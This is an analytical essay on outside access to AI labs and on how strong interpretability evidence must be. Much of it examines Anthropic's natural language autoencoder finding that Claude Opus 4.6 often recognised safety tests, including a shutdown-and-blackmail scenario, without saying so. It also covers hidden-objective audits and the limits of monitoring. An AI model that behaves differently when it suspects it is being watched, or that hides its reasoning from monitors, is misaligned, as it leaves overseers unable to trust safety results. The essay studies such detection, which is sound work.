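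OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms. Depending on the task, assessors may see saved versions of models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and documentation, and may talk to the staff responsible.

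Goodfire's stated task is to analyse model internals. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That may be very useful to OpenAI, but outsiders shouldn't treat it as an independent check on OpenAI's claims about what its models represent.

Apollo Research has placed six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They will assess, among other things, whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its developers' control. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

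Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the clearest terms for outside access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' written reasoning, many transcripts, some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, and its safety documents, but the listed access does not include activations. Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and will report publicly what it asked for and what it got. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends.

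Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public sees only the findings about released models, which may be redacted. Transluce stresses that this arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

Critics told NPR that OpenAI's new AI safety programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations involved seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with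 the organisations.

Talking to staff is often the only way to find out what the analysts tried before the version they wrote up. The final report may not mention that a probe failed on three layers before it worked on a fourth, but a colleague would probably know.

### Why developers withhold weights

OpenAI has explained that once the weights of its open models are out, a determined attacker can retrain a model to ignore its safety training or to do harm directly, and the company can't add protections or take the model back. The same permanence lets researchers return to BERT years later.

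Anthropic also gives commercial reasons, since information about computing power and training is valuable to competitors. Even a model's outputs can reveal something about how it is built. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models by sending ordinary queries, for under $20. Letting outsiders read activations from every layer would presumably reveal far more.

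These are good reasons for withholding the weights of a powerful model, but they don't apply equally to everything in the table. A probe's direction is of little use to an attacker who doesn't have the model. A list of the layers, prompts and probes the team tried, and the results, would reveal very little about how to build a competitor. The case for keeping some test prompts private is stronger, because a model trained on them might do well on the test for the wrong reason. Teams probably leave out most of the record of their analysis choices because nobody expects them to publish it, and nobody expects it in papers about open models either.

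### Can trusted inspection replace public inspection?

Medicine has long had to deal with restricted data, because trial records contain patients' private information and companies run many of the trials. In 2011 critics argued that trials sponsored by Medtronic had understated the harms of the company's protein for fusing bones in the spine. Medtronic gave its full patient-level data to a group at Yale University, which commissioned two other universities to analyse it separately. In 2013 both teams reported that the protein had little or no meaningful advantage for patients over an ordinary bone graft. Comparisons with the data also showed that the published articles had reported harms incompletely. Other researchers could then apply to use the data.

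So inspection by a few trusted people can overturn a company's account of its own product. But Yale chose the analysts, who had all the data and worked in two independent teams, whereas OpenAI vets Transluce's staff and decides whether they get more access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled what information evaluators should see or how they should report it.

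The Medtronic teams also had the advantage of a mature field, in which doctors broadly agree on how to tell whether a bone has fused. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits of AI companies before auditors have a settled science to apply. There are no agreed methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control, and Cotra argues that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on experts' opaque judgement.

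Restricting who can inspect a network is a serious problem for claims about representations. Nanda had no part in the original Othello study, but he could get the network and test whether it represented pieces as "mine" and "yours". If six approved people had inspected Othello-GPT on a company's premises instead, they would probably have confirmed, correctly, that the nonlinear probes worked, but they might well have missed the better description. An inspector can verify that a company ran the analysis it reported, but finding a control that nobody had thought of depends more on how many people can try.

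Trusted inspection could be enough for a narrow claim with an agreed test. If a company says its lie probe catches 94% of lies at a 3% false alarm rate, an evaluator could write new test cases, run the probe and publish both rates without revealing anything about the architecture. The evaluator would need the right skills as well as access, as Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, points out in EconoTimes. She adds that results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods.

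A developer could go further without releasing any weights by running something like the National Deep Inference Fabric for its own model. Outsiders would submit experiments, and the developer would return only summary results, such as a probe's accuracy on the submitted texts. The developer would have to limit the number of queries to prevent copying of the model, and experiments designed to extract dangerous information would have to be screened out. Someone other than the developer should do the screening, because the developer could otherwise reject the experiments most likely to embarrass it.

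## How much evidence is enough for a claim that matters?

Even people with full access to a network have to decide how much evidence to require. Researchers have recently proposed several standards, which we can assess by applying them to a claim with consequences. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. If so, some of the model's good behaviour in safety tests may be less reassuring than it looks.

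### Four proposed standards

Lee and colleagues want claims about a network's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would count against it, and predictive if we can use it to predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs.

A translation example shows why prediction matters. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish must choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and one neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might represent "doctor", which would be a bias, or "male", which would not. Repeating the analysis on similar data can't distinguish these readings, but they make different predictions for a sentence about a male baker, so testing such a sentence could.

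Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, and none meets all three requirements:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model must base its prediction on concepts that experts have labelled, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray. An expert can correct one of these concepts and see whether the prediction changes. Attention maps show how strongly a model links each word to the others.

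Ratings for whole families of methods are coarse, because some autoencoder designs are much more stable than others and whether a truth probe works can depend on the layer.

Hu and colleagues judge each step of an argument instead of each method. Their six principles amount to six questions:

- How much does the result depend on the measurement?
- Is a neuron, a latent, a circuit or something larger the right thing to study?
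- Does the network use the information?
- What does the component do with it?
- How do the components depend on each other?
- What stays the same under other conditions, or in another network?

Researchers can easily skip the question of what to study, because they tend to explain behaviour in terms of whatever their tool finds. Neuroscientists could still read information about a task from a population of brain cells after excluding every cell that responded selectively to it. Anyone who had studied only the selective cells would have missed this. Researchers may also need to return to this question after answering the last one. If a circuit's algorithm recurs in a retrained network but its attention heads don't, the claim should be about the algorithm.

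*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They should report how much error the best explanation leaves, whether other explanations do equally well, how uncertain the result is and how it compares with null models. They should also say whether their claim is descriptive, predictive or causal.

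The paper distinguishes four things that can go wrong. The estimate may be off by chance, even the best explanation may fit badly, several explanations may fit equally well, or the researchers may have measured something other than what they claim.

The Mechanistic Validity project has the longest checklist. Its *Case Study* applies 27 criteria to sparse autoencoder features, under five headings drawn from philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability. The pharmacological criteria treat steering like a drug, with doses and side effects. Raising the Golden Gate Bridge latent to about five times its typical activation makes the model talk clearly about the bridge, while raising it to ten times or more makes the text incoherent. Researchers rarely measure what else changes at each dose.

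The evidence for autoencoder features was weak under all five headings. The project rates most latents "Proposed", its lowest grade, and says the best ones approach "Causally suggestive". It names three main gaps: whether another method finds the same features, whether another training run does, and whether anyone has ruled out other labels.

*Case Study* says nobody has systematically compared whole dictionaries across seeds, but Paulo and Belrose have since done so. It also says that an unreliable instrument can't give valid results. That is fair for the individual labels, but too strong for latents that divide a real subspace differently with each seed.

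### What each standard would reject

Suppose a team labels a latent "deception" because deceptive texts activate it most, and shows that amplifying it makes a model's replies more deceptive. Lee and colleagues would reject the claim if the latent disappeared in a second training run. Hu and colleagues would accept that the latent affects deception but not that it represents deception, since many kinds of edit could have the same effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would also require the team to steer with random directions and report any other label that fits equally well. The Mechanistic Validity project would have the team test whether sarcasm and fiction activate the latent too, and whether amplifying it makes the model less fluent or accurate.

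None of the four would accept a label based only on the texts that activate a latent most strongly. They all want a test that the claim could have failed, some sign that the result doesn't depend on a single run or method, and wording no broader than the evidence. But Lee and colleagues count instability against a method, while Hu and colleagues treat it as a reason to look for something more stable at another level.

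They also leave open how much evidence is enough. Mahale's rule for filing a circuit with a regulator does set a number, but only for agreement between analyses.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

The claim about Opus 4.6 comes from a tool that turns activations into English, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The tool consists of two modified copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt to describe an activation, which is inserted where a word's vector would normally go. It writes four or five short passages. The other copy, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of the original activation from those passages alone.

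If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

*FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)*

Suppose guessing the average activation every time gives a mean squared error of 0.5, and the reconstructions give 0.2. The score is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. The autoencoders for Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

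Training adjusts both copies to reduce the reconstruction error. The verbalizer generates descriptions, and training makes those that lead to good reconstructions more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activation more accurately from those descriptions.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the team first taught it to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had shown Opus 4.5 pieces of text and asked what a language model reading them "must be 'thinking about'". Learning to imitate these summaries was enough to bring the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The main training then penalized the verbalizer for drifting far from their style.

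### Why a false description can score well

A description can score well on reconstruction by identifying an activation, even if it also says something false about it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the activation. If so, replacing the second claim with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" might hardly change the score.

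Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a human reader will learn the truth. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "English" whenever a text was in French and "French" whenever it was in English, and the reconstructor learned to swap the words back. The score would stay the same, although every statement about the language would be false. The same is true of any consistent relabelling.

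Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes of this kind. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the passages and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly. A code that depended on the exact wording would probably not have survived these changes. But translation preserves false statements as well as true ones, so the test doesn't show that the descriptions are true.

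Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how true an autoencoder's claims must be for it to score well. They trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from ordinary summaries, and the other from summaries that Claude had written to be false. After training, the first scored 0.70 and the second 0.68, even though 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims were implausible as descriptions of the text. Most of the first autoencoder's claims were implausible too, and the plausible share fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training.

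Both autoencoders usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain most of the result. An autoencoder that started from only the paragraph about the last word scored 0.67.

Other outside work supports the same conclusion. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from an autoencoder that Anthropic had released for Qwen. Only about 2% of the changes clearly worsened the reconstruction. That is a lower bound on the share of claims that reflect information in the activation, since the test also missed most cases in which the activation was known to carry the information.

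*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four released autoencoders and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the autoencoders' claims. The figure for the Qwen autoencoder was 92.6%, which fits well with Zhang and Turner's result. However, some of the unsupported claims could be true of the model without being in the text.

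Even so, the descriptions are informative. A judge given only a description could pick out the text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can be right about the topic and likely next words but include a made-up name.

Invented details are a bigger problem when someone has to choose between similar accounts. Denamganaï had an AI judge pick the true account of a conversation from a set in which the false accounts differed from it by only one or two details. The judge closed 92–100% of the gap between a baseline without relevant evidence and a perfect score when it had the transcript. When it had only the autoencoder's description, it closed 12% of the gap for Qwen and about 25% for a Gemma model.

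Descriptions also omit information that is in the activations. In another of Denamganaï's experiments, a hint in the prompt sometimes caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Opus 4.6 is much more capable than Qwen, and its autoencoder makes fewer false claims. Zhang and Turner cite figures from Anthropic's work showing that 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% for people and other entities and 24% for details. Its reconstruction score was about 0.61, lower than Qwen's, so better reconstruction doesn't go with more accurate descriptions across models.

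### What Anthropic found in Opus 4.6

One safety test checks whether the model will resort to blackmail after it learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined, and nothing it wrote indicated that it suspected a test. But the autoencoder's description of the model's activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

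To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated a description for each token. An AI grader then checked each description for signs that the model knew it was being tested. A single positive description was enough to flag the whole transcript. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

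The table combines results from the paper with those in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement:

| Source of the transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark | 26% of problems |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

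Ten of the 16 evaluations had more than 5% of their transcripts flagged. In seven of those, the model never mentioned a test in its own text.

The 5% threshold is not very secure. The team treated the 4% rate for Claude Code as a rough noise floor, but with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The low rate on claude.ai is more reassuring. Both flagged Claude Code conversations were about designing evaluations, so the measure can flag conversations that discuss tests even when the model isn't being tested.

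### Did the model believe it?

Nobody can directly check what Opus 4.6 believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at whether their measure changed when the model's suspicion should have changed. They compared tests with real use and also ran two experiments.

They steered the model with a direction taken from the difference between a prompt saying that it was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't. Steering towards testing raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

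These results could have gone the other way, so they are evidence, but they don't distinguish belief from other explanations. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. The steering experiment is further weakened because the team added the testing direction at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer's output may simply reflect what the experimenters put in.

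On the benchmarks, one description counted as awareness of being tested was that a text was "consistent with swebench task format". But a model could recognise the format of a well-known benchmark without concluding that anyone was testing it.

Better experiments would separate a model's belief that it is being tested from its recognition of text that looks like an exam. Researchers could compare real requests that look like exam questions with realistic prompts that the model has other reasons to think are a test. If the state is a belief, the measure should be higher for the realistic prompts. Harding's use condition also requires the state to affect the task, so researchers would want to check whether changing this state alone makes the model behave worse in a safety test.

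### Other checks and outside replication

Several other findings from the same autoencoder held up when the team used different methods. When the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, turned that change into a steering direction and applied it to the model, the rhyme in a poem changed about half the time. In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculator rigged to return 492 but still reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate method that traces the influence of features supported this.

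The autoencoder also helped with an audit of a model that Anthropic had trained to hide an objective. An AI auditor without access to the training data found the objective in 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoder, and in under 3% with other tools. That is a clear improvement, though most attempts still failed. The result also depended on the layer, since autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed some of the model's odd habits but not the reason for them.

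These results make the tool more credible, but none is about whether Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test. The outside studies don't settle that either, and none of them repeats the measurements on Opus 4.6. Anthropic released its code and several autoencoders for open models, which allowed outsiders to find so many false claims. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and got similar reconstruction scores, but found that false claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in Claude.

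### The claim against the four standards

| Standard | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Partly met | Anyone can read selected descriptions, but not the activations or most of the transcripts |
| Reproducibility | Partly met | Three kinds of comparison agree, but all rely on the same autoencoder |
| Shareability | Not met | The code is public, but Opus 4.6's activations and autoencoder are not |
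| Control of error | Partly met | Real use and edited prompts provide controls, but no experiment separates belief from recognising test-like text |

The evidence better supports a narrower claim. The verbalizer's only input is an activation, so a large difference in how often it mentions tests must come from the activations or from chance. It is reasonable to conclude that Opus 4.6's activations often carry information about test-like situations when its text doesn't mention them. Showing that this information amounts to a belief would take more evidence.

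Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their measure isn't calibrated, so 26% doesn't mean that the model thought it was in a test 26% of the time. Reading 100 tokens per transcript would probably flag more transcripts, even if the model hadn't changed. The percentages are more useful for comparing one test with another.

### How strict should researchers be?

Šekrst and Geld worry about how people outside the laboratory will interpret a fluent description of a model's internals. Anthropic's announcement described turning Claude's thoughts into text, and some news outlets reported it in similar terms. A regulator might then treat a description as the model's testimony, or the absence of a suspicious description as proof of innocence. Weak evidence could do more harm here than no evidence, because people might stop looking for better evidence.

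They therefore want each description to have one field for identifying the activation and another for explaining what it does. Anything in the second field would remain a hypothesis until it had passed an intervention test. They would also report the autoencoder's error rate on claims people can check, as a minimum estimate of its error rate on claims they can't. That minimum is a guess, since nobody knows whether the two kinds of claim are wrong equally often, but reporting it would usefully remind readers that fluent writing is not evidence of accuracy.

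The case for more freedom starts from how discoveries happen. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model switched to it, as though the model had inferred the user's native language. The team suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

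If the team had needed to prove what the descriptions meant before acting on them, they might never have looked at the data. Once they had found the faulty data, the accuracy of the descriptions no longer mattered much. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is strict about published claims but also exempts work meant only to generate hypotheses.

Šekrst and Geld accept this for exploration but object that the follow-up check is missing where people need it most. Researchers can search training data for bad translations, but they have no record of whether a model is secretly planning to deceive them.

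This is a strong objection to announcing that a model believes something, but a weaker one to using the tool as a warning, because a warning doesn't need a proven mechanism. A smoke alarm is useful to people who don't know how it works, provided it usually goes off when there is a fire and rarely goes off when there isn't. For a warning, the rates of missed cases and false alarms matter most, and how low they need to be depends on what people will do in response.

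### How costs set the threshold

Suppose a model has behaved well in a safety test, and a developer wants to know whether the result is spoiled because the model recognised the test. Let *p* be the probability that it is spoiled, *F* the cost of acting when there was no need, and *M* the cost of failing to act when there was. Acting is worthwhile if *pM* is greater than *(1 − p)F*, which means that

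*p > F / (F + M)*

Suppose that needlessly redoing the test with more realistic prompts is a loss of 1 unit, and relying on a spoiled result is a loss of 50. The developer should redo the test if *p*, the probability that the result is spoiled, is above 1/51, or about 2%. If needlessly shelving the model is a much greater loss, say 200, the developer should shelve it only if *p* is above 200/250, or 80%.

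Suppose 100 of 1,000 such results are spoiled. A warning appears for 60 of those and for 45 of the 900 sound ones.

| | Spoiled | Sound | Chance that the result is spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| No warning | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

A warning easily justifies redoing the test, but it doesn't justify shelving the model. A response that drastic requires few false alarms. If only 9 sound results produced a warning instead of 45, the chance that a warning is correct would rise to 87%, which would be enough to justify shelving.

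As the bottom row shows, even when the tool gives no warning, the chance that the result is spoiled is 4.5%. This is above the 2% threshold, so the developer should redo the test anyway. The tool would have to catch at least 83 of the 100 spoiled results to bring that chance below 2%.

Nobody knows the autoencoder's real error rates on Opus 4.6, but there is a clear sign that it misses cases. In the blackmail test, the model openly stated suspicion in more transcripts than the autoencoder flagged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is because they sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. But even tokens right next to the stated suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it.

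Researchers could estimate both rates by training models to recognise particular fake tests without saying so, then running the autoencoder on those tests and on ordinary conversations. The results might overstate the autoencoder's accuracy, because planted knowledge may be unusually easy to find. But an autoencoder that missed most of the planted cases would be unfit to show that a safety test was sound.
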